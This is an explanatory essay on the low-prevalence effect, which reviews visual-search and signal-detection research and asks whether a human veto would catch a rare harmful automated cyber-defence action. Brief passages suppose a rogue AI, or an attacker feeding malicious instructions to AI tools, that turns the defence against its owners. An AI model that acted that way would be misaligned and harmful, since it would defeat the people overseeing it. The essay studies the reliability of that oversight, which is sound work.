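# The low-prevalence effect: why people miss rare threats, and whether a human veto over automated defence would catch a rare harmful action

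## Rare targets and the human veto: the terms needed

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people searching for something to miss it more often when it is rare than when it is common. Psychologists have studied it mainly in visual search, the task of finding a particular object among others in an image. Their interest came from jobs outside the laboratory. Wolfe (2016) explains in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that airport screeners and radiologists have to find important targets that hardly ever appear, such as the cancers present in three or four of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening in North America. The effect may also matter in a newer kind of work, overseeing automated decisions that are nearly always right and stopping the occasional wrong one.

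### Two jobs

An airport screener looks at an X-ray image of each tray and either clears the tray or rejects it, usually for a search by hand. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that screeners often take only about six seconds over an image. Objects overlap and show through one another, colours represent density and material, and passengers are waiting in line. Screeners reject some trays because they see a knife, and others because the contents overlap too much to rule one out. Guns and bombs almost never appear.

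The other job is in a security operations centre, the team that watches over an organisation's computers. Software monitors the network, and when it finds signs that an intruder controls a machine or an account, it isolates the machine (cuts its network connections) or blocks the account. A human supervisor sees what the software is about to do and can stop it. Almost every action is correct, and the supervisor should let it proceed. Rarely, an action would do harm, for example by cutting off a healthy server that a hospital depends on or locking out the administrators who are fighting the intrusion.

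A screener and a supervisor with a veto both look through many harmless cases for a rare harmful one. The screener has to give an answer for every tray, but the supervisor lets an action through by doing nothing. A harmful action can therefore pass either because the supervisor examined it and thought it was harmless, or because the supervisor never looked at it.

### Why defenders authorise actions in advance

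Asking a person before acting takes time, and intruders have become fast. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, tracks "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first foothold and the move to a second system. In criminal intrusions during 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the shortest was 27 seconds. One intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike sells automated defence and draws these figures from its own cases, so it has an interest in the conclusion that intruders are fast.

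Governments give the same reason, though more cautiously. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian government, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners, describes software that responds to suspicious events by following "playbooks". A playbook sets in advance what the software does when a given event occurs, such as quarantining a machine, blocking some network traffic or revoking a password. According to the guidance, such software matches the speed of attackers who use automation, to the extent that it automates the response. Staff still use their judgement, but they do so earlier, deciding once for a whole class of events rather than case by case.

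The journalist David Geer argues this more strongly in *The Intent Architect*, a 2026 prize essay published by AFCEA, a military communications association. Geer calls a 20-minute wait for approval "an eternity" against an automated attacker, and wants commanders to set the aims, let the software act and review its actions afterwards. Geer's example is an imagined attack, but if CrowdStrike's numbers are even roughly right, a 20-minute wait would use up most of an average breakout time.

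### The veto window

With a veto window, the software announces an action, waits for a limited time and then carries it out unless a person objects. This is a compromise between asking for approval first and not asking at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) places it at step six of a ten-step scale that starts with fully manual work.

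A veto differs from an approval in what happens when nobody responds. LimaCharlie, a security software company, documents an approval scheme in which a request to isolate a machine lapses after ten minutes. If nobody answers, the machine stays connected and the software only tags it for monitoring, so inattention leaves attackers alone. Under a veto, the software would isolate the machine unless someone objected, so inattention would let harmful defensive actions through.

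Veto windows have existed in commercial products. In an older version of its containment service, the network-monitoring company Rapid7 let customers speed up or cancel a containment action from a phone or computer before it ran. Rapid7 then removed the decision prompt. Its release note, *Response Actions and Active Response 2.0* (2023), lists time to action, complexity and set-up time among the reasons.

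Current practice has moved further in that direction. In 2026 Microsoft added automatic device isolation to its Defender security software and published a timeline of one use at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. After a user opened a malicious file, two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. The software selected isolation at 09:25:02, started it at 09:25:16, and had the machine off the network by 09:25:28. This took 128 seconds and needed no action from an analyst. Isolation eventually expires, and staff can release the machine sooner if they judge it safe.

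This is human supervision, but the supervisor can only undo an action after it happens. To veto an action without slowing the QNET sequence, the supervisor would have had to act in the 14 seconds between decision and execution. That is longer than a screener spends on a tray, but short for working out whether an intruder really controls a computer. A longer pause would give the supervisor more time, but it would give the intruder the same extra time. Vetoing and reversing call for much the same judgement about whether an action is one of the rare wrong ones, so research on rare targets applies to both. Unlike a veto, though, a reversal comes after the hospital's server has already been offline.

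### How a harmful action gets into the stream

The simplest way for an automated defence to cause harm is by mistake. The Australian guidance warns that badly configured software may mistake a user's or system's regular behaviour for an incident, isolate that user or system and disrupt services. Vendors work to keep such mistakes rare. Microsoft states in its documentation that it holds the detectors behind these containment actions to a confidence of 99% or higher. It defines confidence as precision, the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. It also tests new detectors in a mode that records what they would have done before it lets them act.

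An attacker can also cause a harmful action by influencing what an automated defence observes. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a test of this by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. He built a small network with 18 user accounts and simulated an intruder's behaviour across them. Once the activity crossed the software's confidence thresholds, the defence disabled all 18 accounts, including the administrator's, and nobody could use the network. Microsoft declined to comment on Enriquez's paper. It advises customers to keep the feature on and exclude accounts and devices where necessary, and it points out that they can reverse any action.

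The attacker in that test was a person in a laboratory. A rogue AI, meaning one that works against the intentions of the people responsible for it, could in principle play the same role if it could affect the defender's inputs. If the defence relies on AI models, those models may be open to influence too. CrowdStrike counted more than 90 organisations where attackers had fed malicious instructions to legitimate AI tools, although it does not report that these were defensive tools.

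Induced actions also make a 99% figure less reassuring. In Enriquez's network, the software was responding to behaviour that looked like an attack because somebody was staging one. A measure of detector precision could count those detections as correct even though the resulting lockout was what the attacker wanted. The figure is therefore a rough guide to how often the software errs by itself, but it doesn't show how often somebody might turn the software against its owner.

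A supervisor cannot always tell at a glance whether an action is correct or harmful. CSO Online also recounts a real incident from the spring of 2025, in which Defender correctly contained an account after its user had typed a password into a fraudulent site. The analysts did not realise that their own software was causing the restrictions spreading across their devices, so they assumed a break-in was widening and called in the security leadership. The opposite mistake, taking a harmful action for a correct one, is just as easy to imagine.

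### Four outcomes and one misleading percentage

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the target is present. Wolfe notes that it is 50% in a standard laboratory search task and 0.3 to 0.4% in breast screening. Airports raise it artificially by adding fake weapons to the images of real bags. Donnelly and colleagues mention one study of working screeners in which fake weapons appeared in 4% of cases, well above the rate of real threats.

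Every yes-or-no judgement about a target has four possible outcomes. For the supervisor, the target is a harmful action and "yes" means a veto. This may confuse readers who know security software, because when the software isolates a healthy machine, its false alarm is the supervisor's target. The table gives invented counts for two supervisors. Each oversees 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, so the prevalence is 0.1%.

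| Outcome | What happens | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hit | Harmful action stopped | 0 | 8 |
| Miss | Harmful action goes ahead | 10 | 2 |
| False alarm (false veto) | Correct action stopped | 0 | 40 |
| Correct rejection | Correct action goes ahead | 9,990 | 9,950 |

Supervisor A never vetoes anything, so A is right in 9,990 cases out of 10,000, an accuracy of 99.9%, but lets all ten harmful actions through. Supervisor B stops eight of the ten but also makes 40 false vetoes, which lowers B's accuracy to 99.58%. When targets are this rare, overall accuracy depends almost entirely on how people treat the harmless cases. The figure that matters for safety is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the supervisor stops, which is 0% for A and 80% for B.

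However, only eight of B's 48 vetoes were justified, so B would learn on review that five in six had been mistakes. A false alarm at an airport typically leads to a hand search, but a false veto may leave a real intruder connected to the network. Forty false vetoes could do more damage than the eight harmful actions B stopped would have done. Whether B is the better supervisor depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't show.

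The row of misses is also much harder to fill in for a real workplace than for an invented example. Wolfe observes that when a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient may leave the clinic and the researcher may never hear of them again. A security team may likewise never learn that an isolation it let stand was unnecessary, particularly if an adversary made it look justified.

### Sensitivity and criterion

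A could differ from B in two ways. Suppose a supervisor forms an impression of how suspicious each action looks. Harmful actions look more suspicious on the whole, but some seem routine, and some correct actions seem odd. Sensitivity (written d′) is how well the supervisor's impressions separate harmful actions from correct ones. Better information on the screen or more knowledge of the network could raise it. The criterion (written c) is how suspicious an action has to look before the supervisor vetoes it. Raising the criterion reduces both false vetoes and catches, and lowering it increases both, without changing sensitivity. Wolfe warns that medical writers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, so the word can refer to different quantities in a paper on radiologists and a paper on visual search.

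We cannot tell from Supervisor A's counts which of the two is at fault. Somebody who detects harmful actions well but demands near-certainty before intervening would produce the same counts as somebody who wasn't watching. To separate the explanations, researchers need observers who make some hits and some false alarms, and they need to measure how both rates change with prevalence. In visual search, according to Donnelly and colleagues, hits and false alarms usually both fall as targets become rarer, and people are quicker to answer that no target is present. A stricter criterion would produce this pattern. Wolfe agrees that the criterion is an important part of the effect, but not the whole of it.

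Rarity does not logically imply any of this. A smoke detector with a fixed setting responds to the same share of fires whether they break out weekly or once a century. If people worked that way, a supervisor would be as likely to catch each of ten harmful actions among 10,000 as each of ten among 20, and a catch rate measured in a short exercise full of staged attacks could be relied on afterwards.

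Experiments can test whether they do, within limits. Wolfe's laboratory ran 2,000 trials per observer at a prevalence of 2%, which yields about 40 targets. At the table's prevalence of 0.1%, the same number of trials would yield about two, too few for a reliable estimate, so direct evidence tends to come from targets much more common than a harmful defensive action might be. The tasks also differ, because a screening image stays in view until the observer moves on, while a veto window closes by itself.

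The question is whether rarity itself lowers the catch rate, and by how much. The answer matters because Geer, for one, accepts that attackers may deceive a defensive AI and counts on the human commander to sense that something is wrong. If B scored that 80% in a drill where half the actions were harmful, we don't yet know how many of the ten B would stop when only one action in a thousand is harmful.

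## How much more often rare targets are missed

In most experiments that compare rare and common targets, people miss the rare ones 1.5 to 4 times as often. This holds for trained professionals as well as volunteers. The size of the effect varies considerably with the task, and only one large body of data was collected at a prevalence near the 0.1% that supervisors A and B faced.

### The founding experiment

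Vigilance experiments had already given psychologists reason to expect a similar effect. In these experiments, people monitor a display for an occasional signal, and they detect a smaller share of the signals when signals are rare. But Wolfe points out that those signals are brief. Someone whose attention drifts for two seconds can miss one for good, but they can look at an X-ray again.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether people miss rare targets more often even when they can search for as long as they like. Volunteers decided whether each display contained a tool among pictures of other objects, which overlapped and showed through one another on a noisy background, like the contents of an X-rayed bag. When the researchers lowered the prevalence of tools from 50% to 1% of displays, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false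 feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). The tools were no smaller, fainter or better hidden when they were rare.

The 30% is specific to that task. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers in some experiments miss at least 40% of targets when prevalence is 10% or lower. The effect doesn't depend on clutter. Kunar and colleagues list studies that found it with letters, skin lesions and mammograms, and even with a horizontal line among vertical ones, which people normally pick out easily.

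### What a phone game adds

In real searches such as airport baggage checks and cancer screening, targets often appear in fewer than 1% of cases, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Laboratory sessions are too short to yield enough targets at such rates.

Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs of Duke University got round the problem with a phone game, Airport Scanner, in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on luggage for contraband such as guns and water bottles. For *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which appeared online in 2013, they analysed millions of searches from anonymous records of play held by the game's developer, Kedlin. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players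 found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% of the time for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff later said that the team had replicated the result several times and by then had data from roughly 1.5 billion trials.

Across the items, detection followed the logarithm of frequency:

detection rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Here b is the number of percentage points that detection drops with each tenfold fall in frequency, and a sets the height of the line. Under this formula, a fall from 0.4% of bags to 0.2% lowers detection by as many points as a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, because each halves the frequency. The adjusted R² was 0.92, so an item's frequency alone accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection between items.

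This line cannot be extended to events as rare as one in a million. Suppose it passed through 92% at a frequency of 1% and 27% at a frequency of 0.1%. These figures are only illustrative, since the published percentages are averages over groups of items. Each tenfold fall in frequency would then lower the detection rate by 65 points, so the formula would give −38% at one bag in ten thousand and −168% at one in a million. A detection rate cannot be negative, so the real curve must flatten out somewhere, but we cannot tell where or at what level from a line fitted to more frequent items.

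The game data therefore show only that, within the range they cover, players missed rarer items more often, and missed very rare items much more often than rare ones. They don't establish a catch rate for one-in-a-million events. That rate may not be zero, since a strange enough object might stand out however rarely it appeared. Measuring it directly would take a long time, because a supervisor who oversaw 10,000 actions a month would encounter a one-in-a-million event about once every eight years.

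The game is hard to compare with a supervisor's job for two reasons. Mitroff and Biggs compared different items with one another, so some of the rare ones may also have been harder to recognise. The players also had plenty of other contraband to find. Mitroff thinks they adjusted their search to each item's frequency and gave low priority to what they hardly ever saw. Duke University likewise suggested in its announcement, which Medical Xpress carried as *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), that common items may crowd out the unusual ones. A supervisor of automated defence has no common targets to crowd out the rare ones, because harmful actions of every kind are rare.

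However, the game resembles the supervisor's job in that its targets come in several kinds, each rarer than targets as a whole. Mitroff and Biggs note that cancer is present in about 0.5% of mammograms, but architectural distortion, one sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%. If one defensive action in a thousand is harmful, and harmful actions come in ten equally common kinds, the supervisor will see each kind about once in 10,000 actions. A supervisor who has learned to spot when the system isolates a healthy server may have had no practice at spotting when it locks out an administrator.

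### Trained professionals

People who search for a living may do better than players of a phone game, who have no training and risk nothing by missing a stick of dynamite.

Wolfe and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 125 newly trained officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that runs US airport checkpoints. As part of their final evaluation, the officers searched simulated bags for threats. Threat prevalence was 5% or less in most blocks of trials and 50% in one block. The officers detected a larger share of the threats in the 50% block. The comparison is flawed because they received feedback on their answers only in that block, so feedback changed along with prevalence. Still, nothing in the result suggests that training for the job removes the problem, and the 2026 paper *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* counts TSA officers among the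 groups known to be susceptible.

Cytologists, the specialists who examine cells from cervical smears, have far more experience than newly trained officers. In 2011, Karla Evans and colleagues tested two groups of them, one in Boston and one in South Wales, with photographs of cells. Abnormalities appeared in either half of the photographs or only a few (2% or 5%). When abnormalities became rare, the miss rate rose from 17% to 30% in Boston and from 27% to 42% in South Wales. The two groups judged different photographs, so the difference between their miss rates means little.

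Participants in both of these studies knew they were being tested. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. They took 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and added them to the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience took part, and each inserted case went to just one of them. None reported recognising an inserted case as out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

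The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Most of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible enough to find. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. One of the seven was a 10-millimetre cluster of calcium deposits in the breast of a 56-year-old woman. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

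Evans and her co-authors concede that the setting changed along with the prevalence, but they saw no way to avoid this. Radiologists would notice at once that something was odd if half the women in a clinic had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of healthy cases. The researchers argue that lower motivation cannot explain the extra misses, since radiologists ought to try harder for apparently real patients than for an experiment.

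That is a good reply to one rival explanation, but there is another. Calling a healthy woman's mammogram abnormal had no consequences in the laboratory, whereas in the clinic it would mean more tests and a worried patient. For that reason alone, whatever the prevalence, a radiologist might reasonably report more doubtful cases in the laboratory and so miss fewer cancers. This could explain part of the 18-point gap.

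This matters less for a supervisor with a veto than for a psychologist trying to isolate a cause. An organisation that measures its supervisors in a drill and then relies on the result in service is making the same comparison as Evans and her co-authors. The drill has more harmful actions than real work does, and wrongly vetoing a defensive action in a drill doesn't leave a real intruder connected to the network. Both differences would tend to make supervisors perform better in the drill than in service.

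### A study that did not find the effect

Professionals do not always miss rare targets more often than common ones. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) showed each of ten radiologists and ten novices 2,000 lung images, for at most one second per image. Half the images contained one of three abnormalities. Bullae (air pockets that are medically unimportant when single) appeared in 40% of images, ground-glass nodules (which can be an early stage of cancer) in 8%, and cancers in 2%.

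| Abnormality | Prevalence | Missed by radiologists | Missed by novices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bulla | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Ground-glass nodule | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the common bullae more often than the rare cancers, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. The novices did miss rarer abnormalities more often, but their results varied too much from person to person to rule out chance.

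Nakashima and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' knowledge of which lesions are serious protected them from the low-prevalence effect. That is plausible, since radiologists often leave a single bulla out of their reports even when they see it. But the task was also very easy. The researchers had made the lesions larger than the surrounding blood vessels and given them distinct shades (black for bullae, grey for nodules and white for cancers) so that novices could recognise them. Each of the ten radiologists was shown 40 cancers, and together they missed only 1.5%, or about six, so rarity could have caused few misses. And because half of all images contained something, the radiologists never searched for hours without finding anything.

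The study suggests that the effect may not apply to every expert and every target. If harmful defensive actions were as distinctive as a white spot on a dark lung, and supervisors understood how serious they were, rarity might cause few extra misses. But a harmful isolation may look exactly like a correct one until somebody investigates.

Evans and her co-authors mention another negative laboratory result, in which David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change how well radiologists could separate diseased cases from healthy ones overall. A reanalysis by Gur's team weakens this counter-evidence. It found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as they would if the criterion had moved while sensitivity stayed the same.

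### Why covert airport tests cannot settle the matter

In 2006, undercover agents posing as passengers tried to get fake bombs and bomb parts past TSA screeners at airport checkpoints. Screeners failed 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles International and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare, Police Magazine (2007) reported. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 30% for radiologists and as high as 95% for baggage screeners as real-world parallels to the laboratory effect.

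Bombs are rare at airports, but these tests cannot show how much of the failure is due to rarity, because they measured performance at only one prevalence. Isolating the effect of rarity would require sending the same fake bombs past the same screeners at a checkpoint where bombs were common, and counting how many more they caught. Without that comparison, the failures could come entirely from fake bombs that were hard to recognise. Players of Airport Scanner missed 73% of the rarest items, close to the figure for Los Angeles, but that similarity does not show that the misses had the same cause.

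It is unclear whether the screeners failed at visual search. The agents carried some of the material on their bodies, where an X-ray of their luggage would not show it, so a failure may have been due to a metal detector, a rule about whom to pat down or a hurried physical search. The published percentages also leave out false alarms, so we cannot tell from them whether screeners failed to recognise bomb parts or recognised them but hesitated to stop a passenger.

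Covert testers try to avoid detection, unlike a tumour or a pair of scissors in a game. An adversary who induced a harmful defensive action would also try to make it look routine. The supervisor would then have to catch an action that was disguised as well as rare, and the low-prevalence experiments measure only the effect of rarity.

### Moving scenes and continuous monitoring

In nearly all the studies so far, people examined still pictures, mostly at their own pace. Driving is closer to working within a veto window because hazards are rare and develop quickly, and a driver has only about 1.5 to 2 seconds to notice and respond.

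Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips of real roads, each lasting a third of a second. After each clip, participants reported whether it contained a hazard, such as a braking car, a pedestrian or an animal. Hazards appeared in half the clips in one session (220 of 440) and in 4% in the other (20 of 500). Later experiments changed the feedback, let participants correct their answers or made hazards even rarer. Each row of the table comes from a different group of participants.

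| Experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues | Prevalence compared | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Told "correct" or "incorrect" after every clip | 50% and 4% | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Same, with a chance to correct each answer | 50% and 4% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Told only about missed hazards | 50% and 4% | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| No feedback on individual clips | 50% and 4% | 23.6% | 26.6% |
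| Told "correct" or "incorrect", rarer hazards | 10% and 1% | 36.6% | 56.9% |

In the first experiment, the miss rate more than doubled when hazards were rare, while false alarms fell from 8.6% of harmless clips to 1.4%. Of the 16 participants, 14 missed a larger share of the hazards when they were rare. The researchers also checked whether the difference arose because the high-prevalence session gave participants more hazards to learn from. In the first 40 clips of that session, which held about 20 hazards, the miss rate was still only 18.9%.

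The effect shrank when participants were told only about the hazards they missed. When they got no feedback on individual clips, the remaining difference of three points could have been due to chance. So the size of the effect evidently depends on what people learn about their own answers.

The final experiment came nearest to real driving, with hazards in 10% or 1% of clips. At 1%, drivers missed more than half of the hazards. Each driver saw only five hazards in that session, so one miss changed their score by 20 percentage points, but the average over all 32 drivers is less sensitive to a single miss. Half of the drivers had read a warning about the low-prevalence effect beforehand, and it made no reliable difference.

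The researchers limited each clip to a third of a second because longer clips would have shown the filming driver starting to brake or swerve, which would have revealed the hazard. Any veto window would allow much more time, so the absolute miss rates are a poor guide to a job in which people have 14 seconds or several minutes. The comparison between common and rare hazards is more informative, since viewing time was the same in both sessions.

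Rarity can also slow people down without making them miss the target. Kosovicheva and colleagues describe a driving-simulator study by Vanessa Beanland and colleagues, in which participants reported every bus and motorcycle they saw. They were slower to detect whichever was uncommon on their route. A delay of a few seconds is harmless when someone is reading a mammogram, but it could make a supervisor recognise a harmful action too late to veto it, which has the same result as missing it.

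People watching road clips still see one clip at a time and must respond to each. A lifeguard, like a supervisor with a veto, watches continuously and responds only when something is wrong. *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025) describes a laboratory version of this job. Participants watched 8 to 20 grey discs that faded in and out of view, each on its own cycle, and pressed a key whenever a disc stayed faint for longer than usual. They could not identify a target from a single glance. The probability of a target event was 75% for one group and 25% for another.

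The low-prevalence effect appeared here too, even though a probability of 25% is high by the standards of airports or hospitals. The published summary gives no miss rates, so the result is better evidence that the effect exists in continuous monitoring than of how large it is. Other researchers have since studied why it happens in moving displays, judging by the title of a 2024 paper, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect in dynamic search*.

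None of these experiments involved a security team, but the road study is a rough comparison for Supervisor B, who stopped 80% of harmful actions in a drill where half the actions were harmful. The drivers caught about 82% of hazards at a prevalence of 50%, about 60% at 4% and, in a different group of drivers, about 43% at 1%. If B's performance fell similarly, B would stop about six in ten harmful actions at a prevalence of 4% and about four in ten at 1%. In B's real job, only one action in a thousand is harmful, which is a tenth of that last rate. At that prevalence, a driver who watched all 500 clips would more likely than not have seen no hazard.

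## How rarity and feedback shift the threshold for saying yes

The drivers missed 40% of rare road hazards, compared with 18% of common ones. When hazards were rare, they became less willing to report them, but no worse at telling them from harmless scenes. Most of the low-prevalence effect is this kind of shift in willingness. Part of the shift is what a sensible decision-maker would do, and its size and sometimes its direction depend on what people learn about their own mistakes.

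### The signal detection model

Researchers separate sensitivity from criterion with a model called signal detection theory, which represents a supervisor's impression of each action as a number. The numbers for correct actions form a bell curve around a low average, and those for harmful actions form a bell curve of the same width around a higher average. The curves overlap, and the supervisor vetoes every action whose number exceeds a certain value.

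Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the averages to the value at which vetoing begins. Both follow from the hit rate H (the supervisor's catch rate) and the false alarm rate F (the share of correct actions that the supervisor vetoes):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Somebody with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A positive c means the person leans towards "no", and a negative c means they lean towards "yes". Supervisor B, who stopped eight of ten harmful actions and 40 of 9,990 correct ones, has a d′ of about 3.5 and a c of about 0.9.

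The model also shows where the criterion ought to be. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing and that a share p of actions is harmful. A veto is worthwhile if the supervisor's impression is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a correct one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The first bracket is the number of correct actions for each harmful one. The second is small when misses are much worse than false alarms. For bell curves of equal width, the ideal criterion is then

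c = ln β / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a more general formula that includes rewards for correct answers. In the paper, an "ideal observer" is someone who follows this formula and so makes the best possible decisions from imperfect impressions.

### A worked example

Suppose a supervisor has a d′ of 2 and counts a miss and a false veto as equally bad. If half of all actions are harmful, β is 1 and the ideal criterion is 0. With that criterion, the supervisor stops 84% of the harmful actions and 16% of the correct ones.

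If only 1% of actions are harmful, there are 99 correct actions for each harmful one. β is therefore 99, and the ideal criterion is ln 99 / 2, or about 2.3. Only about 10% of harmful actions look suspicious enough to exceed it, so the hit rate falls from 84% to 10% with no change in eyesight or skill.

Over 10,000 actions, this supervisor would miss about 90 of the 100 harmful ones and make about five false vetoes, for a total of 95 mistakes. Keeping the old criterion would reduce the misses to 16 but add about 1,570 false vetoes. Approving every action without looking would result in 100 mistakes, so if all mistakes count equally, the best possible supervisor makes only about five fewer mistakes than no supervisor at all.

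Misses and false vetoes rarely do equal damage. If a miss does 99 times as much damage as a false veto, the two brackets in the formula cancel out, so the ideal criterion returns to 0 and the hit rate returns to 84%. The supervisor then stops about 19 correct actions for each harmful one.

| Share of harmful actions | Damage from a miss, relative to a false veto | Criterion (c) | Harmful actions stopped | False vetoes per harmful action stopped |
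|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 84% | 0.2 |
| 1% | Equal | 2.3 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 99 times | 0 | 84% | 19 |
| 0.01% | 99 times | 2.3 | 10% | 49 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 times | 0 | 84% | 1,900 |

Nineteen false alarms per catch can be reasonable. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, cancer might be present in 0.5% of breast-screening images, while 5–10% of cases might look suspicious enough to need more testing, which is ten to twenty suspicious cases for each cancer. Clinics can accept this because a second examination usually does far less harm than an undetected cancer.

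At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the same criterion of 0 would produce about 1,900 false vetoes per catch. If a miss were only 99 times as damaging as a false veto, those false vetoes would do far more damage than the catch prevented, so the ideal supervisor would go back to missing nine harmful actions in ten. A miss would have to be about 10,000 times as damaging as a false veto to justify the 84% catch rate.

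Locking every administrator out of a hospital's network during an attack might be that damaging, but wrongly isolating one office laptop surely isn't, since a false veto might leave an intruder free to spread. A supervisor could sensibly demand less evidence before stopping an action that affects many machines, which a single criterion for all actions would not allow.

Rarity causes the most misses when harmful and harmless cases look alike. Better information helps more than any choice of criterion. At 1% prevalence, if misses and false vetoes are equally bad, increasing d′ from 2 to 4 would raise the ideal supervisor's catch rate from 10% to 80%, with about one false veto for every ten catches.

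### Is it rational to miss rare targets?

Missing most rare targets is rational if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible. A person who wants to reduce the total damage should also require stronger evidence before saying yes as targets become rarer, unless the damage from a miss grows in proportion. So a higher miss rate is not by itself evidence of flawed human judgement.

The criterion people adopt isn't necessarily the right one. Supervisor B's criterion of 0.9 would be ideal at a prevalence of 0.1% if a miss were about 40 times as damaging as a false veto. But B might have settled on it for an unrelated reason, such as the number of complaints B received last month.

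In the road study by Kosovicheva and colleagues, when drivers learned after every clip whether they were right, their average criterion rose from 0.24 at 50% prevalence to 0.99 at 4%, a shift of 0.75. The ideal shift is about 1.3, however serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, provided that this stays the same at both prevalences. This is because prevalence and the seriousness of the errors add separately to the ideal criterion. An observer with the drivers' sensitivity who minimised the number of mistakes would have missed about half of the rare hazards, whereas the drivers missed 40%.

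By that standard, the drivers reported rare hazards too readily. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports a similar pattern in groups of about 200 people whose expectations or rewards favoured one answer over the other. In every condition, they moved their criterion in the right direction, but not far enough to earn the most they could.

People may move their threshold too little for several reasons. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes one model in which people misjudge how common targets are, what each outcome is worth or how closely targets resemble other items. People may also follow a different rule. In *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search*, Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026) hid every item in the display, so participants could only guess whether a target was there.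 They learned to answer "present" about as often as targets occurred, a strategy called probability matching. At a prevalence of 25%, this strategy gives the right answer 62.5% of the time, whereas always answering "absent" would be right 75% of the time. When the researchers left part of the display visible, participants used a mixture of strategies.

People also fail to move their criterion when they should. In Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, novices judged whether pictures showed blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. One group first worked with feedback, ending with a long stretch in which only 20% of the cells were blasts. The feedback then stopped and the prevalence rose to 50%. The group's criterion should have dropped to around 0, but it averaged 0.89 and showed no reliable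 change over the next 120 pictures.

This stickiness could matter in an attack. Suppose a supervisor has gone months with hardly any harmful actions, and an adversary then induces dozens in one afternoon. The ideal criterion would fall at once, but a supervisor who didn't realise conditions had changed might keep applying the strict criterion that suited the quiet months.

*Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher's article in Scientific American, argues that people have little voluntary control over such adjustments. It says that telling yourself a rare target is important does not help much, because the brain searches for rare cancers as it would for lions in a park. The road study is consistent with this, since warning people about the effect made no reliable difference.

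The laboratory evidence shows that people adjust to rarity in a partly sensible way, though by less than would be ideal if all mistakes counted equally. But in a real job, a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. A worker whose threshold has adapted to the number of mistakes, regardless of how much harm each one does, will miss far too many threats.

### Evidence from 29 publications

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues published a meta-analysis of visual search experiments that compared a low prevalence (1–30%) with a medium one (40–60%) and from which they could calculate both d′ and c. It included 62 comparisons from 29 publications, with tasks ranging from finding a letter T among Ls to examining medical images and luggage. The previous meta-analysis, from 2017, had 37 comparisons from 13 publications.

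The shift in criterion was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), where g is the difference between the average criteria at medium and low prevalence, divided by the standard deviation across observers. The minus sign means that people were much stricter about saying yes when targets were rare. If criteria follow a bell curve, about 96% of observers at low prevalence would be stricter than the average observer at medium prevalence.

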